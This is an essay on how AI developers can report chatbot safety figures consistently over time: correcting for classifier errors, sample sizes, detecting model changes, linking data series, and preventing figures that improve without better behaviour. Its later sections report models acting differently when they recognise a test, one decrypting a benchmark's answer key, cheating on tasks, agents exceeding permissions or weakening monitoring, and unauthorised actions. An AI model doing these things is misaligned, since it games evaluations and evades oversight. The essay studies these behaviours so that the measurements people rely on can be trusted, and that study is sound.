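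Standardising figures for the mix of users works less well if the product itself changes those users. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that long use of AI can weaken critical thinking and make some people emotionally dependent. If a chatbot made its users more dependent, and the company adjusted its figures for the number of dependent users, the adjustment would remove part of that harm from the report.

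### Errors in the classifier

A classifier can miss bad messages and flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad messages it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless messages it doesn't flag. Specificity matters a lot when bad messages are rare, because even a small error rate on the many harmless messages produces many false flags.

If 500 of a million messages (0.05%) are bad, a classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 400 of them. If its specificity is 99.95%, it also flags about 500 of the 999,500 harmless messages. The company reports about 900 bad messages, or 0.09%, which is nearly twice the true rate. The table compares this quarter's result with two possible changes in the next quarter.

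| What changes | Bad messages | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 400 | 500 | 0.09% |
| The true rate halves | 250 | 200 | 500 | 0.07% |
| Specificity rises to 99.97% | 500 | 400 | 300 | 0.07% |

A big improvement in the chatbot and a tiny improvement in the classifier produce the same reported rate. When the chatbot does improve, the reported rate falls by only 22% while the true rate falls by half, because the number of false alarms does not change.

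Epidemiologists have long had the same trouble with screening tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The reported rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) times the share of harmless messages. Solving for the true rate gives the formula above. In the example, the numerator is 0.0009 + 0.9995 − 1 = 0.0004 and the denominator is 0.7995, so the true rate is 0.0005, or 0.05%.

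The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the company improved its classifier but went on using the old specificity of 99.95%, the formula would turn the reported 0.07% into 0.025%, and the company would announce that the problem had halved when it had not changed. The formula can also give a negative rate if the classifier flags fewer messages than its assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce. A negative result is therefore a useful sign that the error rates are out of date or too uncertain.

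*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to almost 10%. Much of this uncertainty came from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 people known not to have HIV.

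Rare faults in chatbots require much larger samples. To know a false-alarm rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, staff would have to label about 190,000 harmless messages by hand. Even then, the corrected rate would be uncertain by about a quarter of its value. Checking the flagged messages by hand usually takes less work. In the example, staff would review the 900 flagged messages out of a million and confirm 400. Dividing 400 by the sensitivity of 80% would give the true total of 500.

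The sensitivity is harder to establish because the 100 bad messages the classifier missed are somewhere among more than 999,000 unflagged ones. A company can search for them with other methods, such as user complaints or a second classifier, but it will tend to find the most obvious ones. The people who label messages make mistakes and, like OpenAI's clinicians, often disagree, so a written rule for settling disagreements also has to stay the same from one period to the next.

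For outsiders to apply the correction themselves, a developer has to publish:

- the number of messages the classifier examined and the number it flagged;
- how many bad messages people labelled, and how many of those the classifier caught;
- how many harmless messages people labelled, and how many of those it flagged;
- how staff chose the labelled messages, when, and from which version of the system;
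- which version of the classifier produced the figures.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows that this is not much to ask. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. It reports that the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, corrects its results for these errors, and states that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs. A sample of 164 is adequate for something common but far too small for a fault that affects one message in 2,000.

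A confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, should account for uncertainty from both the sample of messages and the human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula and free code for this, along with a method for dividing a limited labelling budget between good and bad examples. For a common behaviour, with a fairly mediocre AI judge, about 200 labelled examples can give an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

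It is less clear whether a company can label messages once and reuse the error rates for later versions. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is really good. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma about 13 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared between the two models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

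The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Two versions of the same chatbot will often be more alike than Qwen and Gemma are, but an update that changes the chatbot's tone, as the sycophantic GPT-4o did, could easily change how well a classifier recognises its faults. Companies should therefore label a new sample for each major version. Labelling each version separately doesn't fix a bad judge. In the biology test, one method that used separate labels got the direction of the difference right but roughly tripled its size. Fiedler recommends making weaker claims when a judge performs this badly. For a regular report, that might mean publishing the level but saying that nobody can tell whether it has changed.

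### How much data it takes to see a change

Even a perfect classifier would give slightly different figures each quarter. If the true rate is 0.05%, a random sample of 10,000 messages contains five bad ones on average but could easily contain two or nine.

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the rate has fallen from 0.05% to 0.04%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a change where there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its "power"). The number of messages needed in each period is roughly

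7.85 × (0.0005 + 0.0004) ÷ (0.0005 − 0.0004)²

which is about 700,000. The 7.85 comes from the chosen error risks. Because the difference is squared, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many messages.

The 700,000 messages are enough only if every label is accurate. With the imperfect classifier from the example, the company needs about 2.1 million, even if it knows the error rates exactly, because false alarms add noise and missed messages shrink the difference. The largest developers handle far more messages than that, but a small company may not, and a large one may not have enough if it wants separate figures for teenagers or for a less common language. Messages from the same conversation also tend to resemble one another, so a million messages from 50,000 conversations contain less information than a million from separate conversations. Sampling one message from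 each conversation avoids this but gives short conversations more weight.

A report with many figures will contain some false alarms. If a company tests 20 unrelated figures at the 5% significance level and none has really changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Companies should say how many comparisons they made, and readers should wait another quarter to see whether a small change persists.

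The limits given earlier for self-driving cars and AI agents with no serious incidents come from a simple calculation. If an event has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the highest rate that fits the result at the usual 95% level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a particular operation.

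The limit is higher if the monitor misses events. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known fault patterns in agents that handled transactions, and in one test reported no faults. If a monitor catches one event in five, the limit after n trials with no detected events is 15/n instead of 3/n. So a company that reports zero events should also publish the number of trials and its best estimate of how often the monitor would have caught a real event.

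### ChatGPT and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt to measure how a chatbot changed over time, shows how much the choice of test items can matter. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One test in the first version of the study asked whether a given number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy seemed to drop sharply, and *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple…* (Confino, 2023) put the fall at 98% to 2%. Many users already suspected that the model was getting worse.

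Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the model had switched from nearly always guessing "prime" in the March version to nearly always guessing "composite" in the June version.

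Chen and colleagues then revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but by much less than in the original version.

| Numbers in the test | March version of GPT-4 | June version of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 98% correct | 2% correct |
| 500 composites without small factors | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| 500 primes and 500 randomly chosen composites | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |

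The revised result doesn't quite fit Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that all the versions were equally bad at this, probably because they excluded composites with factors below 30 so that a model couldn't get the answer just by looking at the last digit. The composites in the revised study included plenty of even numbers and multiples of five. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a company that switched from one to the other between reports would show a trend even if its model hadn't changed.

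The June version had also stopped working through the problem. The prompt told it to think step by step, but its answers averaged about four characters, down from 638 in March. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, so most of its advantage came from following the instruction. The change in behaviour was real, and annoying for anybody whose software relied on the old answers, but it doesn't show that the model had lost an ability. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it is very hard to tell in general whether these models were getting better or worse.

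The study's coding test was flawed because it checked whether the model's whole answer would run as a program. The June version therefore lost marks for adding text around the code, even when the code was correct. Outsiders discovered these problems quickly because the researchers had published their prompts and the models' answers, and because OpenAI still offered both versions. A percentage published in a company's report without the test items would have been much harder to challenge.

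### Detecting changes from outside

Running a full set of tests every hour is expensive. Researchers have since found very cheap ways to detect that a model has changed, without identifying how.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some companies return the highest of these probabilities to customers who access the model through software. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use them to detect changes in a model. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities. Because these vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, the method compares averages over many requests. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year, compared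 with $146 or more for older methods.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three involved models whose weights are public, where customers might expect stability because anyone can download the original. They found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how many of the 37 were real changes to a model and how many were new hardware or software.

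Only about 23% of the endpoints researchers could reach returned probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the text of the reply. It looks for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first tokens. After a tiny change to the model, one of the two stops appearing. The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of them in its public changelog, which said it had redirected requests for a model made by the French company Mistral to an entirely different model. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token.

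Such a detector can show a company when to repeat its behaviour tests, including after changes that nobody planned. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company noticed, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. The detector can't show whether a chatbot has become more sycophantic, and most of the changes it catches may be harmless. Outsiders can also compare the dates of detected changes with the versions listed in a company's report. This works for models that software can reach directly, but less well for consumer chatbots. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers with a chatbot disclosed which exact version was behind it.

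### Linking an old series to a new one

No company can keep its methods unchanged forever, as OpenAI warned when it published its mental-health figures. A reporting rule can still keep the figures comparable if it sets out what companies must do before, during and after a change in method.

Before the first report, the developer freezes a set of test items, together with the settings, the system prompt and the grading instructions, and then runs the whole set on every version. Because a frozen set gradually becomes less representative of real use, *RADE* (2026) recommends also testing each update on a second, fresh set. It also proposes measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from a refusal to an answer. This reveals changes that cancel out in the average. If a new version fixes 50 failures in a set of 1,000 items but fails 50 items that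 the old version passed, the score stays the same even though 10% of the outcomes have changed.

The developer also needs to know how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a "null test", which compares two independent samples from the same model. If two runs of an unchanged chatbot differ by 1.5 percentage points, a one-point difference between versions is weak evidence that its behavior has changed.

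Each definition then gets a number and a date, as software does. If the policy on self-harm changes in May, the report should say that version 3 applied until then and version 4 afterwards. This would be new for the industry. None of the nine companies Abraham and Bucknall studied tied its content policy to a particular model version, and only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, in a form that customers could also request.

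When a definition, test or classifier changes, the developer runs both the old and new methods on the same messages for at least one full period. In the classifier example, the old method would give 0.09% and the new one 0.07%. Since the messages are the same, the difference must come from the classifier. As Fiedler notes, a company can run a new classifier on messages that people have already labelled, so replacing one doesn't necessarily mean labelling everything again. If the system itself changes at the same time, the developer also has to run the new tests on the old version, as OpenAI did in October 2025. A rule should therefore require companies to keep the previous version of the system in working order until the next report is out.

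The company then needs to revise the earlier figures (the back-series), ideally by running the new method on a stored sample of old messages. If privacy rules or deletion promises prevent that, it has to estimate. It might multiply the old figures by the ratio from the overlap period or subtract the difference, but the two methods can give different answers. If the old classifier reported 0.13% a year earlier, multiplying by the ratio of 0.07 to 0.09 gives 0.10%, while subtracting 0.02 percentage points gives 0.11%. Subtraction is right here because the new classifier differs only in raising fewer false alarms. If its sensitivity had also changed, neither method would be exact, and the company would do better to correct both series with the Rogan-Gladen formula.

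The report should show the original figures beside the revised ones, with a range for each and the reason for the revision. The range for a revised figure should be wider, because linking the two series adds uncertainty. If the company can't link them, it should mark a break and start a new series, and any chart should leave a gap instead of joining the points. An overlap will show how much of the improvement came from choosing a more flattering definition, though it won't stop a company from making that choice.

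### What drug-safety reports do

Drug companies have had to solve many of these problems. After a medicine goes on sale, they send regulators periodic safety reports in a format set by an international guideline, ICH E2C(R2). Each report has a data lock point, a cut-off date after which no new information goes in. In the European Union, a report covering up to a year is due within 70 days of that date. The cut-off makes clear which period the figures describe, and the 70 days give the company time to analyse them.

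In each report, the company also estimates exposure, meaning how many patients took the drug, both during the period and since the drug first went on sale. It must explain its method and use the same one from one report to the next. If it has good reason to change the method, it gives results from both methods in the first report that uses the new one, which is the overlap described above. The company also names the version of the medical dictionary it used to classify side effects.

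The tables of side effects give interval figures, which cover the latest period, next to cumulative ones. Suppose a company has received 90 reports of liver damage among 600,000 patients, including 30 reports among 100,000 patients in the latest period. The rate in that period was 3 per 10,000 patients, up from 1.2 before it. Cumulative figures alone would hide much of this increase, but interval figures for a rare side effect might be too small to interpret on their own. Reporting both would also work well for confirmed break-ins by AI agents.

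The drug figures are still rough. Doctors and patients report only some side effects, publicity can produce a burst of reports, and companies often have to estimate the number of patients from sales. An AI developer can measure use more accurately, by counting the messages or tasks its system handles. But a chatbot may change several times within one reporting period, while a medicine usually keeps the same composition for years. A cumulative rate for "ChatGPT" since 2022 would average dozens of systems, so an AI report would have to count events and usage separately for each version.

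## Preventing better figures without better behaviour

A developer could follow every rule about versions, overlaps and cut-off dates and still publish figures that improve while its system stays the same. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests somebody built. Improving the score without improving the behaviour is gaming, and it often happens without any intent to deceive, because a team that has to improve a figure by the end of the quarter will try whatever improves it.

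### How a figure can improve by itself

The easiest way for a company to improve its figures without improving its systems' behaviour is to count fewer incidents. Suppose its agents exceed their permissions 100 times in three months, and it classes 40 of those cases as severe. If a stricter reading of "severe" excludes ten of them, the published number of severe cases falls from 40 to 30.

Choices about what to measure are hard to spot when each option is reasonable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of capability scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Safety figures involve the same decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which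 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 with its fallback models scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Anthropic disclosed this, but a company that published only the score for the model alone would look a little better without lying.

Choosing a favourable sample can make a bigger difference to the figures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used AI judges to grade 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission appeared in 1.9% of sessions from a public dataset and 0.0% of sessions from Transluce's own traffic. The users, tasks and models differed, so both figures can be right, and a company free to choose its sample could publish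 either.

A developer can also train a model on the test items, or on close copies of them. Such training can be useful. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI found that improving the model's performance on tests built from the real incidents led to safer behaviour in production. But once the company has trained the model on those tests, its scores no longer show how it handles situations it hasn't practised.

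An operator can improve its figures by changing how its system handles only the cases that are measured. California's companion-chatbot law requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they make. An operator could raise that count sharply by adding a helpline number to the reply to every message containing the word "suicide", including a student's question about *Romeo and Juliet*. People who described their distress in other words would get no more help than before.

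A company can raise its reported adherence to a model spec by weakening the spec. If "never state a falsehood" becomes "aim to be accurate", adherence rises even though the chatbot gives the same answers. Chan, who raised this danger, thinks developers might still work privately on behaviours they had dropped from the spec and describe them publicly once they had succeeded. That would help users, but readers would learn about a behaviour only after its figure had improved.

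Finally, a company may report fewer problems because it checks less of its systems' activity. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this to improve a statistic. Still, a count of blocked requests would have included none from those chats, and a reader could have mistaken their absence for good behaviour.

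### Models that recognise a test

A model may infer from an artificial-looking scenario that it is being tested and behave differently. This can distort a company's figures even if the company does nothing to cause it.

Researchers can count how often a model writes that it may be in a test, but models sometimes recognise a test without saying so. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always express. To look for unstated awareness, the company uses a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Anthropic applied the tool to a transcript in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 supported a heavily dependent user over many simulated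 months. The model behaved well and nobody had mentioned grading, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise.

The newest figures come from the November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, a judge found that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

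These percentages don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result. The early version of Mythos 5.1 sometimes took an unauthorised action while internally treating the environment as fake, so better behaviour can't be assumed. cheema objects that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2, both of which readers would need in order to correct its safety scores.

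A small outside experiment shows how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
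| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer whose test contained such a hint would report a fall of 46 percentage points between the two versions, compared with 23 points without the hint. The newer model did improve, but half of the larger fall comes from its response to a single sentence. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and the results come from one artificial task.

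Test recognition can also make a system look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests than in the real work. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective raised its score substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective lowered its score. This may fit with peralice's result, because the added sentence in that test also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

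A series of reports can mislead if the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in real use changes over time. If each new model is better at inferring what a test is for, scores will rise even if behaviour in real use stays the same. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track this gap, and a reporting rule could require companies to report it alongside the test scores.

Dropping transcripts in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic did this when choosing case studies for one investigation, but warned that it was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness. Abandoning a compromised test is more honest, but it interrupts the series of results. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test of blackmail and other extreme behaviour because Claude Haiku 4.5 so often recognised the test (quoted in Willison, 2025).

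### Effort moves towards the measured task

Publishing one figure can make other behaviour worse even if nobody manipulates the figure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a study of how employers should pay people whose work involves several tasks. Their standard example is a teacher who gets a bonus for pupils' test scores and so spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

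In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks and finds extra effort on one more tiring when already working hard on the other. The employer can measure only the first task. The best reward per unit of measured performance is

(B₁ − d × B₂) ÷ (1 + N)

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. The term d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces, and N grows with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 2 and d is one half, the best reward is zero. The loss of unmeasured work would cancel out whatever a bonus gained in measured work.

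The model assumes that workers do some unmeasured work without a bonus, as most teachers do. It also allows d to be negative, which means that work on one task makes the other easier. In that case, rewarding the measured task improves both. OpenAI's experience with tests built from real incidents looks like an example.

A published figure works like a bonus, because a good one brings customers and praise. If a law requires figures on short conversations, which are cheap to test, but not on the slow growth of dependence over months, a safety team with a fixed budget has a reason to move people from testing long conversations to testing short ones. Anthropic says in its Mythos 5.1 card that its automated behaviour tests have relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, and these are the areas most likely to lose resources.

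Holmström and Milgrom also found that employers do better to give easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could apply this by having a separate team look for unfamiliar faults and not judging that team on the published figures.

### Choosing the luckiest version

Developers usually make several candidate versions before releasing one. Suppose ten are equally safe, and each gets a test score with a standard error of one point, meaning that chance typically moves the score up or down by about that much. Some candidates will be lucky. The highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With two candidates the excess is 0.56 points, and with 100 it is 2.5. (These figures assume that the errors follow the usual bell curve.)

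If the candidates really differ in safety, it is sensible to choose the one with the highest score, but that score still overstates its safety. When true safety varies by about as much as the measurement error, the highest-scoring of ten candidates scores about 2.2 points above average, and only half of that gap reflects a real difference in safety.

Selection distorts a series most when the number of versions tested changes. A company that tests one version in spring and ten in summer gains 1.5 points from luck alone. If it tests ten each time, each score is too high by a similar amount, so the trend is little affected. With little extra work, the company can run the chosen version again on fresh items and publish the second score, together with the number of versions tested.

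*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of selection in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores equally noisy, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high by chance.

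The researchers also found that adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on questions from the same source from about 24% to 50%. The Arena's operators disputed how much private testing mattered, partly because a model keeps collecting new votes after its release, which reduces the effect of early luck. A safety score in a quarterly report is not corrected this way unless somebody runs the test again. Meta also benefited from promoting Llama 4 with the Arena score of an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the model it released.

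### Surgeons who turned away the sickest patients

The best-known evidence on whether people game published performance figures comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass operations in December 1990, and surgeons' rates soon afterwards. Pennsylvania followed in 1992.

Some surgeons take on much sicker patients than others, so the states adjusted the death rates using a statistical model that predicted deaths from each patient's age and illnesses. The adjusted rate is the surgeon's actual death rate divided by the expected rate, multiplied by the state average. But a surgeon can see that a patient is frail in ways the model doesn't record. Turning that patient away improves the surgeon's figure and leaves the patient without the operation.

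Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied whether this happened. They used records from 1987 to 1994 on elderly patients insured by Medicare, the federal health programme, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Deaths among surgical patients can't reveal the harm to people whom surgeons rejected, so the researchers also followed everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack, so choosing whom to operate on would do little to change who was in this group.

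After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Their hospital costs in the year before surgery, a rough guide to how ill they were, fell by about 4% to 5%. Heart-attack patients as a whole did not become healthier, so the most likely explanation is that surgeons were choosing patients differently. More heart-attack patients had bypasses, but the extra operations went to the healthier ones. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which was a benefit, but overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run.

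Doctors' own accounts support this. In a Pennsylvania survey by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1996), 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Other studies found more favourable results. Using New York's data, Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) found that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41% in three years.

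| New York bypass patients | 1989 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% |
| Expected death rate, given recorded illnesses | 2.62% | 3.54% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% |

The actual death rate fell by only 21%. The rest of the improvement is real only if patients were sicker in 1992, and hospitals supplied the records of how sick they were. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld (1995) found that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in two years. They attributed about two-fifths of the fall in risk-adjusted mortality to changes in how hospitals recorded illnesses. Some of this may have been more careful record-keeping, since hospitals had little reason to note every illness before the reports began, but changes in recording did not prevent any deaths.

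Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) avoided the dispute over records by using unadjusted mortality among Medicare patients. Between 1987 and 1992, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationwide. They found no sign that New Yorkers were increasingly leaving the state for surgery, although an earlier study from the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio had reported more high-risk patients arriving from New York. But William Ghali and colleagues (1997) found a comparable fall in mortality in Massachusetts, which had no public report card.

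These findings can all be true. Surgery in New York probably did get safer, and some patients who needed it probably didn't get it. Dranove and colleagues' study is better designed to judge the overall effect, because it included people who didn't have surgery and judged how ill patients were from earlier hospital bills, which surgeons couldn't alter. It covers only two states with report cards and the first few years of reporting, so it can't show whether the harm lasted.

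A chatbot can turn people away too. If the published figure is the share of bad replies in conversations about suicide, the developer can improve it by making the chatbot end those conversations, or by making the classifier less likely to label conversations as being about suicide. A rule should therefore define the group to be counted before the chatbot can affect who is in it. It could count everyone whose first messages show signs of a crisis, including people whom the chatbot refused or cut off, and report what happened to all of them.

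### What the defences can do

Each of the common defences blocks one route to a better figure and leaves others open.

| Defence | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test items | Training on the exact questions | Writing and guarding new items; outsiders can't criticise what they can't see | Training on similar questions; test recognition |
| Random timing | Temporary improvements around a known date | Staff and computing time at short notice | Permanent tuning to the test |
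| Independent sampling | A favourable choice of conversations | Privacy protection and secure access | Grading errors; conversations missing from the records |
| Paired measures | Improving one figure at the expense of its partner | More testing and a longer report | Harm that neither figure covers |
| Fixed definitions | Narrowing what counts | Categories that go out of date | Favourable sampling; test recognition |

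Test questions and answers are harder to keep secret when the model can search the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a public test of web research and decrypted its answers, although the encryption had been enough to keep them from casual readers. But complete secrecy would have hidden the flaw in the prime-number test of ChatGPT, which outsiders corrected because they could see the questions. A reasonable compromise is to keep current test items secret, then retire and publish some of them after each report.

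Random test dates work only if someone other than the developer picks them and the developer tests whatever version is in use that day. This prevents a company from tightening its filters just for the week of each quarterly test. But random checks are a poor way to catch brief failures. One check per quarter would almost certainly have missed Grok's antisemitic posts.

Independently sampling real conversations is the best way to keep models from recognising that they are being tested, because those conversations aren't staged. Zhang's study avoided the problem this way but couldn't reliably compare models, since each had handled a different, non-random set of sessions. Access is the bigger obstacle because outside evaluators generally can't see users' private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. The most informative evidence therefore often stays with the companies.

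Developers can get part of the benefit before release by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method, which takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has the new model continue from the earlier part of each. The prompts look natural because real users wrote them. But those users were talking to an older model and might have said something else to the new one. The developer also still chooses which conversations to replay.

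Paired measures work when the easiest way to improve one figure worsens the other. A chatbot that refuses everything scores perfectly on refusing harmful requests but terribly on answering harmless ones. Anthropic publishes both figures. Its Mythos 5.1 card reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Either result alone would have been misleading. For agents, a drafter could pair permission breaches with the share of tasks completed, and monitor flags with the share of planted violations that the monitor catches.

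Fixed definitions are the easiest defence to put in place and should come first. They can use the same numbered versions and overlap periods that already help keep figures comparable. But they do little on their own, because no matter how strictly a state defines a death, a surgeon can still improve their reported death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

### Whether a gamed series is better than none

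Supporters of public reporting can fairly reply that people can still learn from an imperfect series of figures. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum (2004) found that New York hospitals with poor published results lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and then improved. Readers can also allow for some kinds of gaming. If a company always overstates its results by two points, its figures still show the trend. Concealment makes a report less useful to customers, but not necessarily useless.

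This reply works if gaming only makes the figure less accurate, but not if the company games it by treating people worse, as Dranove and colleagues found surgeons doing. Even if readers had known that the surgeons' figures were misleading, the rejected patients would still have gone without surgery.

Before choosing a figure, a drafter should ask how a company could most easily improve it, and whether doing so would leave users worse off. Relabelling a few borderline cases is tolerable, and an auditor may catch it. But if a company could improve a figure by abandoning users in a crisis, that figure should be published only alongside another that would reveal this.

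Holmström and Milgrom's result also suggests keeping the stakes of any single number low. A law can fine a company for a false, late or missing report without fining it for a bad score. The company then has somewhat less pressure to improve, but also less reason to avoid the users who are hardest to serve.

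## Deciding what the public sees and what stays confidential

California's legislators moved SB 53's assessments of internal risk from public view into confidential summaries, and companies will ask for the same treatment for figures on how their systems behave. They usually give six reasons: trade secrets, help to attackers, users' privacy, candour inside the company, legal liability, and information useful to rivals. Each is a good reason to withhold something, but most don't apply to the rates, totals and version dates in a regular report on behaviour.

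### What each ground for secrecy covers

US law protects a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A classifier's instructions or a training method can easily meet that test. The share of replies in which a chatbot flatters its users probably can't, because a competitor could not build anything with it. A bad figure may drive customers away, but that harm comes from embarrassment rather than from giving competitors something they can use.

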